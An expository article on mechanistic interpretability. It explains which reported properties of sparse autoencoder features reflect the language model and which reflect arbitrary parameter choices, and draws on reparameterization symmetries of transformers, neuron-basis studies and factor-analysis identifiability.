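# Which Properties of Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Fixed by the Data, and Which by the Choice of Parameters

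## What does a sparse autoencoder report, and what would make it a fact about the model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its inner workings. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE learns a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers publish these units with descriptions, strengths and relations to one another.

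Some of what researchers publish about SAE features describes the language model, and some of it only reflects an arbitrary choice of parameters for the model or the SAE. Statisticians met the same problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

### From activations to latents

Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of n numbers for each token, called the activation vector x. Most SAEs take x from the residual stream, the running activation vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

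An SAE turns x into a second, longer list z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = s(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a matrix with m rows, b is a list of m offsets, and s is a function that sets most entries to zero. A common choice of s is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder. Its matrix D, called the dictionary, has m columns. Usually m is far larger than n. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million units on activations from GPT-4.

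Each unit is a latent. Latent j consists of a row of the encoder, a column d_j of the dictionary, which is its direction, and a number z_j, its latent activation, which differs from input to input. The latent fires when z_j is above zero. Written out, the decoder is a sum,

x̂ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m,

and the vector z_j d_j is the contribution of latent j.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. In the ReLU version the loss is

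‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on large or numerous activations, and the experimenter sets its weight λ. Gao and colleagues preferred a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest latent activations for each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. They chose it partly because the penalty shrinks every positive activation toward zero, including those that should be large.

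Neither version of the loss has a term for meaning or for what the language model goes on to do with x, so it helps to distinguish two words that the literature often uses interchangeably. A latent is a unit that the SAE has learned. A feature is the property of the model that researchers take the latent to capture, and they still have to establish whether that property exists.

### What researchers read off

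| Quantity | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Direction | The dictionary column d_j |
| Activation size | z_j on one input, or its mean over the inputs where the latent fires |
| Firing frequency | The share of tokens on which z_j is above zero |
| Top-activating inputs | The passages with the largest z_j |
| Angle between two latents | The cosine between d_i and d_j |
| Ranking of latents | An ordering by activation, frequency or effect on the model's output |

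Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting passages on which it fires, looking for what they have in common, and writing a short description. Language models now do much of this work. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated test in which a language model proposes a description from activating examples, and the score measures how well that description predicts the latent's activation on fresh text. The description is an inference from the activations, so it can be wrong even when the activations are recorded correctly. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every occurrence of "stop" still gets a high score.

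Researchers use a latent's direction and contribution to intervene on the model. They can strengthen or suppress the latent to steer the model's behaviour. They can also remove its contribution from x, run the later layers, and record the change in the model's output, which is called the ablation effect.

### Temperature and the simulated coin

An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this is because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2. Other comparisons hold on both scales. The hotter object is still hotter, and ratios of temperature differences stay the same. The difference between 30 and 60 °C is 1.5 times the difference between 10 and 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit these differences are 54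 and 36 degrees, also a ratio of 1.5.

Reparameterizing a neural network is like changing the temperature scale. It changes the weights but leaves the computed function exactly the same. Some papers call the choice among such weights a gauge, a term from physics. A property is invariant under a given kind of reparameterization if its value stays the same under every reparameterization of that kind. The kind must be stated because a property can be invariant under one kind but not another. For example, the order of two temperatures is invariant under the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it would reverse on a scale that ran from hot to cold.

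In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a statistical model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. They give a simulated coin toss as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. However many tosses we observe, we can learn only this ratio, not μ and σ themselves. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

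The strict definition is often stricter than necessary, so statisticians also speak of identifiability up to a stated set of equivalent answers, for example up to the order in which the components are listed. They also state their assumptions, which can be facts or mere conventions. Setting σ to 1 by convention gives μ a unique value but adds no information about the coin. The zero of the Kelvin scale, however, is a physical fact, so ratios on that scale are meaningful, and an object at 60 °C is about 10 per cent hotter on it than one at 30 °C.

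### Two places to put a matrix

Leave the offset b_dec aside and write the SAE's approximation as x ≈ Dz. There are two places where an invertible matrix can enter without spoiling it:

Ax ≈ (AD)z

x ≈ (DM⁻¹)(Mz)

The first line is a change of activation basis. It turns x into Ax and D into AD, and leaves z unchanged. If the model's weights change to match, later layers undo A, and the model computes what it computed before. The SAE's encoder matrix becomes W_enc A⁻¹, so each latent receives the same input as before. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works this out for relabelings and sign changes of the residual coordinates, where the encoder and decoder change but every latent activation stays the same. The symmetries of the residual stream are all of this kind, though a given architecture permits only some matrices A.

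A change of latent basis, the second line, turns z into Mz and D into DM⁻¹ and leaves x and the language model unchanged. This is the indeterminacy of factor analysis. Cui and Xu (2026) note in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* that transforming the hidden variables and applying the inverse to the matrix that links them to the observed ones does not change the distribution of the observations.

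A small example shows the difference between rotating the activation basis and rotating the latent basis. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the first fires on an input, with strength 2. Then z = (2, 0) and x = (2, 0). Rotating the activation basis by 45 degrees changes the activation vector to (1.41, 1.41) and the first latent's direction to (0.71, 0.71), but z is still (2, 0). Applying the same rotation to the latent basis instead leaves x at (2, 0) but changes z to (1.41, 1.41), so two latents fire instead of one. The sum of the latent activations rises from 2 to 2.83, which increases the sparsity penalty.

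The example also suggests why an SAE leaves less freedom than factor analysis. After a change of latent basis, an encoder of the same form must still produce the new code, and that code must have no negative entries and be mostly zeros. Most choices of M break these conditions, though renumbering the latents never does. Latent rescaling, which multiplies a latent's activation by a positive number and divides its dictionary column by the same number, also keeps the code sparse and the reconstruction unchanged. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, prevents this rescaling by resetting every dictionary column to length 1 after each batch of training data.

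Both operations are called rotation. In factor analysis the word refers to M, and "rotation methods" pick an easily interpreted answer from all the equivalent ones. In work on transformers, a rotation of the residual stream refers to A. Sparsity is a condition on z, and changing the activation basis does not change z. Someone who knows that factor analysis cannot settle the rotation may wrongly conclude, on hearing that the residual stream can rotate, that the choice of latents is equally arbitrary. Someone may also wrongly suppose that sparsity, because it rules out most rotations of the latents, picks out a preferred set of axes for the activations.

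For the same reason, a dictionary can be identifiable without its entries being invariant. Suppose the data determine the dictionary D up to the order of its columns. A colleague who has rewritten the model with a matrix A will collect activation vectors Ax instead of x, and those data will determine the dictionary AD, again up to column order. Each dictionary is identifiable from its own data, but the entries of its columns are not invariant because they depend on how the model was written.

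### Three ways to fail

Suppose a paper reports a property of latent 4,071. The property might not be a fact about the language model, for any of three separate reasons.

What an SAE reports may vary across equivalent weights of the model. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, imagine two language models that give identical outputs on every input, though their hidden coordinates may differ. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, needs new weights when the coordinates change, but the score it gives each input stays the same. In an SAE, the entries of d_j correspond to the probe's weights, and z_j corresponds to the score. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 in one copy of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy that computes the same function. A claim that a latent writes mainly to coordinate 17 is therefore a claim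 about one copy. A researcher who only wants to edit a single downloaded model can reasonably take its coordinates as given. That doesn't help support a claim about what the model represents, because, as Lee and Kondor point out, settling on one set of weights does not make its coordinates part of the information represented.

The property may also vary across equivalent weights of the SAE while the language model stays the same. A latent's index, such as 4,071, is an obvious example, since anyone can renumber the latents. The size of an activation is a less obvious one, because it depends on the length of the dictionary columns. A rule such as requiring unit-length columns is useful because it makes different groups' figures comparable. But the rule is a convention, like the choice of Celsius over Fahrenheit, which is a matter of human agreement, not of nature, according to the Stanford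 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

Finally, the property may vary across SAEs that fit the activations about equally well. These SAEs may have learned different latents, and there need not be a matrix that turns one SAE into the other. This can happen when two training runs differ only in their seed, the random number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) starts from such disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues list four conditions for two runs to agree in the long run: the same objective, enough data, training that gets close to the best solution, and an objective whose best solutions all share one set of latents. Only a failure of the last condition is a failure of identifiability. More data or better training might fix the other failures, but we can't tell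 from the disagreement alone which condition failed.

Independent training runs can agree and still be wrong. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if every run arrives at the same one, up to some simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if the runs arrive at the hidden quantities that generated the data. For SAEs, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) aims only for statistical identifiability, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check against. It requires independent runs to return nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. (In an ordinary SAE only the order is free, because activations cannot be negative.) An SAE that fails this requirement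 cannot be reliably recovering the true concepts, but meeting it is not enough, because every run can share the same distortion. For example, the penalty on activations shrinks them whatever the seed.

A latent's ablation effect meets two of these criteria but can fail the third. If we rewrite the model with a matrix A, the contribution z_j d_j becomes z_j A d_j, which the rewritten later layers turn into the same output as before. Rescaling the latent does not change its contribution. But a second SAE, trained from another seed, may have no latent corresponding to j, and so no ablation effect to compare with the first.

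## Which changes to a model's weights leave its behaviour unchanged?

Multiplying a language model's activations by a matrix A preserves its behaviour only if changes to the other weights can cancel the effect of A. They can cancel almost any A when the activations pass only through matrix multiplications and additions, but far fewer when the activations pass through normalizers or nonlinear functions. The allowed changes therefore differ between the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP neurons, which pass through different operations.

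### The residual stream

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes every token on its own. Both read the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix W_read, and both write to it by adding a vector that comes out of another matrix, W_write. Now put Ax in place of x everywhere, W_read A⁻¹ in place of every W_read, and A W_write in place of every W_write. A block then receives

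(W_read A⁻¹)(Ax) = W_read x,

which is what it received before, and the vector it adds to the stream carries the factor A like everything else there. The matrix that turns tokens into their starting vectors counts as a W_write, and the one that turns the final vector into scores for the next token counts as a W_read. If the blocks read the stream directly, A could be any invertible matrix.

In practice a normalizer comes first. Llama, Qwen and many other open models use RMSNorm, which divides x by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain:

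RMSNorm(x) = Gx / √(mean of the squared coordinates + ε)

G is the diagonal matrix of gains, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The root mean square is the length of x divided by √n, so A must preserve lengths up to an overall scale. The matrices that preserve length are the rotations, with or without a reflection, and "rotation" covers both from here on.

Replacing each W_read with W_read G and setting the gains to 1 removes the gains without changing the function. Replacing W_read G with W_read G A⁻¹ then undoes any rotation A of the stream. A rotation of a stream with 4,096 coordinates is specified by about 8.4 million free numbers, none of which affects the output.

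If the gains stay explicit, far fewer matrices qualify. The rewritten model needs new gains G′ with G′A = AG, so AGA⁻¹ has to be diagonal. For example, if two coordinates have gains 1 and 2, rotating them by 45 degrees gives an AGA⁻¹ with 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, which no set of gains can reproduce. When the gains all differ, A can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, which makes it a signed permutation. Sweeney proves that the signed permutations are the largest group of rotations that works with explicit gains. Two coordinates could mix only if their gains were equal in every normalizer along the stream. In five public models, Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no pair with tied gains in every layer.

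Folding is itself a reparameterization, so a claim about what the model computes has to hold under every rotation, not only under signed permutations. Signed permutations are useful for moving lists of coordinates between copies of a model, because they map each coordinate to a single coordinate.

LayerNorm, the older normalizer used in GPT-2 and BERT, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. The mean depends only on x's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so A must also preserve or exactly reverse that direction. With explicit gains, Sweeney's theorem allows A only to reorder the coordinates, flip all their signs together, or do both. Sweeney checked both results numerically. Allowed relabelings of seven models changed no output score by more than about 0.0001, but flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2 changed some scores by more than 100.

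Both normalizers also discard the overall length of x, so A may include one positive factor c. Multiplying the token matrix and every W_write by c, with every W_read unchanged, leaves the outputs the same, and exactly the same if ε is multiplied by c². The factor must be the same at every depth because each block's output is added to the x that skips past it, and a standard transformer has no weight on the skip path that could rescale x. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that a separate scale for each layer needs an extra multiplier there. With such multipliers, Mazaheri doubled the stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards. The output scores changed by at most 0.000014, while a measure of how strongly layer 19 influences the final layer exactly doubled. The altered network has a different architecture but computes the same function, so Mazaheri concludes that a number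 which doubles in this way cannot support a claim about the function.

### Inside the attention and MLP blocks

An attention head turns each earlier token's vector into a value vector with a matrix W_V, takes a weighted sum of the values, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O. Replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹, for any invertible matrix B, leaves the head's output unchanged because B passes through the weighted sum and cancels. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) restricts B to rotations because weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, stays the same when B rotates the values but changes when B stretches them. If an SAE is trained on a head's values, those values can still be stretched or sheared without changing the head's output, and this alters the angles between the SAE's latents.

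The attention weights in that sum come from comparing queries with keys, two vectors that each head computes. Queries and keys allow fewer changes of basis than values do. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. A change of basis must commute with these rotations to leave the attention weights unchanged. Within each pair, we can rotate the query and key by the same angle, and scale the query up if we scale the key down by the same factor. A head with 128 coordinates therefore has 64 free angles for its queries and keys, compared with 8,128 free numbers for a rotation of its values.

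The MLP block computes a hidden vector h = s(W_in x) and writes W_out h to the stream. The entries of h are the activations of the MLP neurons, and the nonlinear function s acts on each entry separately. Renumbering the neurons leaves the block's output unchanged if W_in and W_out are reordered to match. No such change to the weights works for a rotation, because rotating before s gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, if the input to a two-neuron ReLU is (1, −1), applying the ReLU and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first and then applying the ReLU gives (1.41, 0). So no change to W_in can produce a rotated h. Bento and Seabra wanted to rotate h for a reason related to number formats, and had to keep the rotation in the model as an extra multiplication, which added 3 to 5 per cent to the running time of the MLP block.

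Rescaling a neuron can be free, depending on s. With a ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and offset by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number, and dividing its column of W_out compensates. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU lack this property. However, Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two branches together:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x), entry by entry.

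The W_up branch of a SwiGLU neuron is linear, so the model's behaviour doesn't change if you multiply the neuron's W_up weights by any nonzero number, including a negative one, and divide its output weights by the same number. A neuron with an activation of −3 in one copy of a model can therefore have an activation of +300 on the same input in an equivalent copy.

| Site | Changes that leave the function the same |
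|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains folded | Any rotation, times one positive scale |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, explicit gains | Reordering and separate sign flips, times one positive scale |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains folded | Rotations that keep or reverse the direction (1, 1, …, 1), times one positive scale |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm, explicit gains | Reordering and one common sign flip, times one positive scale |
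| Values of an attention head | Any invertible matrix (heads that share values share the matrix) |
| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | One angle and one compensated stretch per pair of coordinates |
| MLP neurons, ReLU | Reordering, and a positive rescaling of each neuron |
| MLP neurons, GELU or SiLU without a gate | Reordering |
| MLP neurons, SwiGLU | Reordering, and a nonzero rescaling of each neuron's linear branch |

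The architecture allows these changes whatever the weights are. Particular weights can allow more. For example, if a neuron never fires, its output column can be changed to anything without affecting the model's behaviour.

### Carrying an SAE to a rotated model

An SAE follows a change of activation basis when its encoder matrix becomes W_enc A⁻¹ and its dictionary AD. If the decoder offset also becomes A b_dec, then on the rotated activation vector Ax,

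z′ = s(W_enc A⁻¹Ax + b) = s(W_enc x + b) = z

x̂′ = ADz + A b_dec = A x̂

‖Ax − Ax̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖

The rotation A does not change the length of the reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty depends only on z, which is also unchanged, so the loss stays the same. A TopK SAE keeps the same k latents. Sweeney proves that the losses are equal for relabelings and sign flips, but the same argument applies to any transformation that preserves lengths.

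The construction also works in reverse, so each SAE of one model corresponds to exactly one SAE of the other, with the same loss. Rotating the residual stream therefore doesn't change the best loss an SAE can achieve. Each latent keeps its activations, its top-activating passages and its ablation effect. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, unit-length dictionary columns remain unit-length and the cosine between any two columns stays the same. The rotation changes the n individual entries of a latent's direction, but almost nothing else that researchers publish about it.

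The overall scale c matters more for SAE training. An SAE can keep the same code if its dictionary columns are multiplied by c, but the squared error then grows by a factor of c² while the penalty does not change, so the experimenter would have to multiply λ by c² to restore the balance. If a training rule resets the columns to length 1, the factor c moves into the latent activations.

### Claims that name coordinates

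The individual entries of a direction matter when someone reports which coordinates are the largest. Sweeney proposes auditing such reports by applying a known relabeling to the model, confirming that the outputs are unchanged, comparing the old list of coordinates with the new one, and then mapping the new list back to the original labels.

Sweeney applied the relabeling to steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in TinyLlama, a model with 2,048 residual coordinates. A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. After the relabeling, the vectors' effect on the output changed by less than 0.00003 on average. But the lists of the ten largest coordinates before and after shared only 0 to 0.05 members on average across layers, while two random lists of ten would share about 0.05. Attribution lists, which rank coordinates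 by their influence on the output, also changed. In four models, the lists before and after had 0 of 10 coordinates in common, and all 10 matched once Sweeney mapped the indices back.

Mapping back requires the coordinates' signs as well as their order. Sweeney trained a small add-on that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5 per cent accuracy. The add-on scored 94.4 per cent when moved to a relabeled copy with the right order and signs, but 52.3 per cent with the right order alone, about the same as the model without it. One can recover an unrecorded relabeling by correlating the coordinates of the two copies on the same text, provided that strong negative correlations count as matches. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this method recovered every coordinate, while a search for high positive correlations found only half.

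A list of coordinates can't be translated into a new list after a general rotation, because each old coordinate becomes a mixture of all the new ones. An edit to ten coordinates becomes an edit to a ten-dimensional subspace, which in general no ten new coordinates span. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations that always turn an edit of k coordinates into another edit of k coordinates. So if a paper reports that a latent's direction is concentrated on a handful of residual coordinates, both the concentration and the coordinates' indices depend on the basis in which the model's weights are written.

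A result can depend on the choice of coordinates even if it doesn't refer to any particular coordinate. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many components a dataset contains. In the version Karasan tested, the data form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The method shuffles each column separately, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what shuffled data produce.

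A rotation doesn't change the variances of the real data's components, but it changes those of the shuffled data. Suppose all the variation lies along a single direction and has variance 4. If that direction is the first coordinate axis, shuffling the rows of each column still leaves a component with variance 4, so the method finds no components. Rotating the data by 45 degrees gives two coordinates a variance of 2 each. Shuffling then removes the correlation between them, the largest shuffled variance falls to about 2, and the method finds one component in the same data.

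Karasan measured how often this happens by applying function-preserving rotations to language models. A control on four RMSNorm models left the variances of the real components unchanged, yet the number of selected components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. Across all five models and a fuller version of the pipeline, the median change was only 2 components, out of a typical 39. But the pipeline used the components to classify passages by whether they contained the evidence for an answer, and in the median comparison 26 per cent of those classifications flipped. Repeating the shuffle with new random numbers and no rotation flipped none of 1,200. Scores that Karasan built from dot products between token vectors moved by less than a ten-millionth under rotation, and they separated passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the components did.

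Preprocessing can introduce the same fault into SAE work. Dividing each residual coordinate by its own standard deviation before training makes the scaling depend on the choice of axes, so the SAEs of two equivalent models no longer correspond one to one. Dividing all coordinates by the same number avoids this.

### MLP neurons as units

MLP neurons can't be mixed without changing the model's behaviour, because of the nonlinearity. Every equivalent copy of the model therefore has the same neurons, though their order and, for some nonlinearities, their scale and sign may differ. Researchers can find these neurons without an SAE. This makes neurons attractive units of analysis, but a well-defined neuron may not mean anything, and for years most researchers considered neurons too muddled to study. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that an automated study at OpenAI in 2023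 found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons in modern models are mostly legible. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary and notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

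In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant computational role. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested what could be predicted from them. A judge model given only the description predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Replacing strong activations with ones simulated from the description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.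 The descriptions worked best for the strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

Evidence from neurons' outputs supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a prompt about the evangelist and in one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts, but its output is the same in both cases.

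The sparsity result looks less striking across a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are large, and they matter more than the share to anyone who hopes to follow a computation neuron by neuron. Goodfire's figure also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

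The rescaling freedom of SwiGLU neurons also affects these studies. Flipping the signs of a neuron's weights in W_up and W_out swaps its positive and negative poles without changing the output, so which pole is negative is a convention. The "John" neuron, for example, adds its concept through negative activations, but in an equivalent copy of the model it would do so through positive ones. It is still a fact about the model that a neuron has two poles with different effects. Ranking neurons by raw activation is riskier, because multiplying one neuron's linear branch by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 would move it to the top of the list without altering any output. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's column in W_out before ranking removes this dependence on scale. The raw ranking is probably not badly wrong in a newly trained model, since weight decay discourages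 extreme imbalances between a neuron's input and output weights, but the function the model computes doesn't guarantee this.

### Axes that training prefers

Training can break other symmetries of the function too. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam's first step moves along the gradient, which in the original coordinates changes the first weight three times as much as the second. Adam therefore takes different steps on two equivalent models.

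AdamW stores one squared-gradient average per weight. According to Sweeney, a signed permutation only rearranges these averages, while any other rotation would in general require cross terms that AdamW does not store. So the trained weights may favour some axes even if the architecture treats all residual directions alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reported in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that a few coordinates in trained transformers took on extreme values far more often than arbitrary directions would. They ruled out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision as causes, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam.

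Engineers who wanted smaller models did much of the later work. Storing numbers in four bits works badly when one coordinate is far larger than the rest, because the largest value sets the spacing of all the others. Methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant therefore rotate a model before rounding it, to spread the large values over many coordinates. The rotated and original weights are equivalent before rounding but not after. Bento and Seabra, who describe these methods, also cite work from 2025 that aims to prevent the outliers by changing the optimizer and the normalization. Their own method learns rotations for the values and the MLP hidden vectors during fine-tuning. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B in full precision, it gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 9.56, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. With weights rounded to four bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without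 them, on a single short stretch of test text.

Karasan's data contain another sign that trained axes are unusual. Rotating the model lowered the component count in 5,025 of 7,500 comparisons and raised it in 1,238. If the trained axes were no different from randomly chosen ones, rises and falls should be about equally common. Karasan attributes the imbalance to the particular rotations used, which tend to spread out values concentrated on a few coordinates. But this explanation also implies that the trained models' values were concentrated in that way before rotation. The data do not show that Adam is the cause, since training also adjusts the gains one coordinate at a time.

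The optimizer also matters when training the SAE, which researchers usually do with Adam too. Every SAE for the original model has a partner for the rotated model with the same loss, but training runs that start from partners can produce SAEs that are no longer partners, because Adam's steps depend on the axes. Retraining on a rotated copy may therefore produce different latents even though the rotation removed no information. To test whether a result depends on the model's coordinates, it is safer to transform the existing SAE with A than to train a new one.

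## What can factor analysis and independent component analysis recover?

Even when a language model's weights and coordinates are fixed, there may be many ways to split its activation vectors into components. Factor analysis and independent component analysis (ICA) are older methods for finding such components, and statisticians have worked out what each can determine. Factor analysis recovers only the space that the components span. ICA recovers the components themselves, but it has to assume that they vary independently, which is doubtful for the features of a language model.

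### Rotating the factors

Psychologists developed factor analysis to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The model is

x = Lf + u

Here x lists one person's scores on p tests, measured from the average, and f is a shorter list of m hidden factors, such as verbal ability. The matrix L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The term u is noise that affects each test separately. L corresponds to an SAE's dictionary and f to its code. By convention, the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

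The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Under this model, the covariances of the test scores form the matrix

Cov(x) = LLᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Now change the latent basis by any rotation Q, so that L becomes LQ and f becomes Qᵀf. The new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and

(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ,

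so the covariances are the same as before. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, point out that observing x cannot distinguish between the two versions if the factors are normally distributed, or if we look only at means and covariances. More data would not help, because means and covariances determine a normal (or Gaussian) distribution completely.

Suppose pupils take three verbal and three mathematical tests. In one description, the verbal tests have loadings of 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a mathematical factor, and the mathematical tests have the reverse. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives all six tests a loading of 0.57 on one factor, which could be interpreted as general ability. On the other factor, the verbal tests have loadings of 0.57 and the mathematical tests −0.57, which could be interpreted as a preference for words over numbers.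 In both descriptions, the covariance is 0.64 between two tests of the same kind and 0 between a verbal and a mathematical test. An account based on general intelligence and one based on separate talents can therefore fit the data equally well.

Anderson and Rubin call the space spanned by the columns of L the factor space. Multiplying L by Q changes the axes of this space. They prove that LLᵀ determines L up to rotation. They also show that the covariances determine LLᵀ if, whichever test we delete, the remaining ones include two separate groups of m tests, each with linearly independent loadings. The six tests meet this condition because after any deletion we can still form two separate pairs, each with one verbal and one mathematical test. The covariances therefore determine the factor plane and the noise variances, but not the axes within the plane.

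Varimax, a popular rotation method, chooses the axes by finding the Q that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors. This favours loadings that are either large or close to zero. In the example, this variance is about 0.10 per factor for the verbal and mathematical factors and zero for the rotated ones, so Varimax returns the verbal and mathematical factors.

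Researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything about the pupils from this choice. Rohe and Zeng, in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, recall that Charles Spearman, who founded the field, and many others objected to rotation because the factors seem to be rotationally invariant. Anderson and Rubin distinguish two kinds of restriction on L. Some are "essentially a mathematical convenience", because they only pick one representative from a set of equivalent solutions. Others also restrict LLᵀ, so data can refute them. With two factors, for example, we can always rotate until one chosen loading is zero, so finding that zero is not a discovery. But six zeros in the pattern above require every verbal test to be uncorrelated with every mathematical one, so finding them is a discovery.

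Rohe and Zeng reject the old objection and argue that Varimax performs statistical inference. This can be true if the factors are not normally distributed, because rotating them may then change the distribution of x without changing the covariances.

### Known loadings, unknown scores

Even if we knew the loadings and the rotation for certain, we couldn't calculate a pupil's verbal ability from the six test scores, because the model has eight unknowns for each pupil: two factors and six noise terms. This problem is called factor-score indeterminacy, and it is separate from rotation. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) reviews it.

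The best linear prediction of a factor from the test scores, f̂, has a squared correlation with the factor that we can call ρ². Louis Guttman showed how to turn this prediction into many different factors that all fit the model. Take any normally distributed random number s that has variance 1 and no relation to the tests, and define

f′ = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s

f″ = f̂ − √(1 − ρ²) s

Both f′ and f″ have variance 1, and both satisfy every requirement of the model once we adjust the noise terms to match. The variance of f̂ is ρ², so the correlation between f′ and f″ is ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

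In the example with loadings of 0.8, ρ² is 0.84, so two valid sets of verbal scores can have a correlation as low as 0.68. With loadings of 0.5, ρ² is exactly 0.5 and the correlation can be zero. The two sets of scores could then rank the pupils in unrelated orders, even though both have the same loadings on the same tests. Peeters concludes that the loadings alone do not determine what a factor means.

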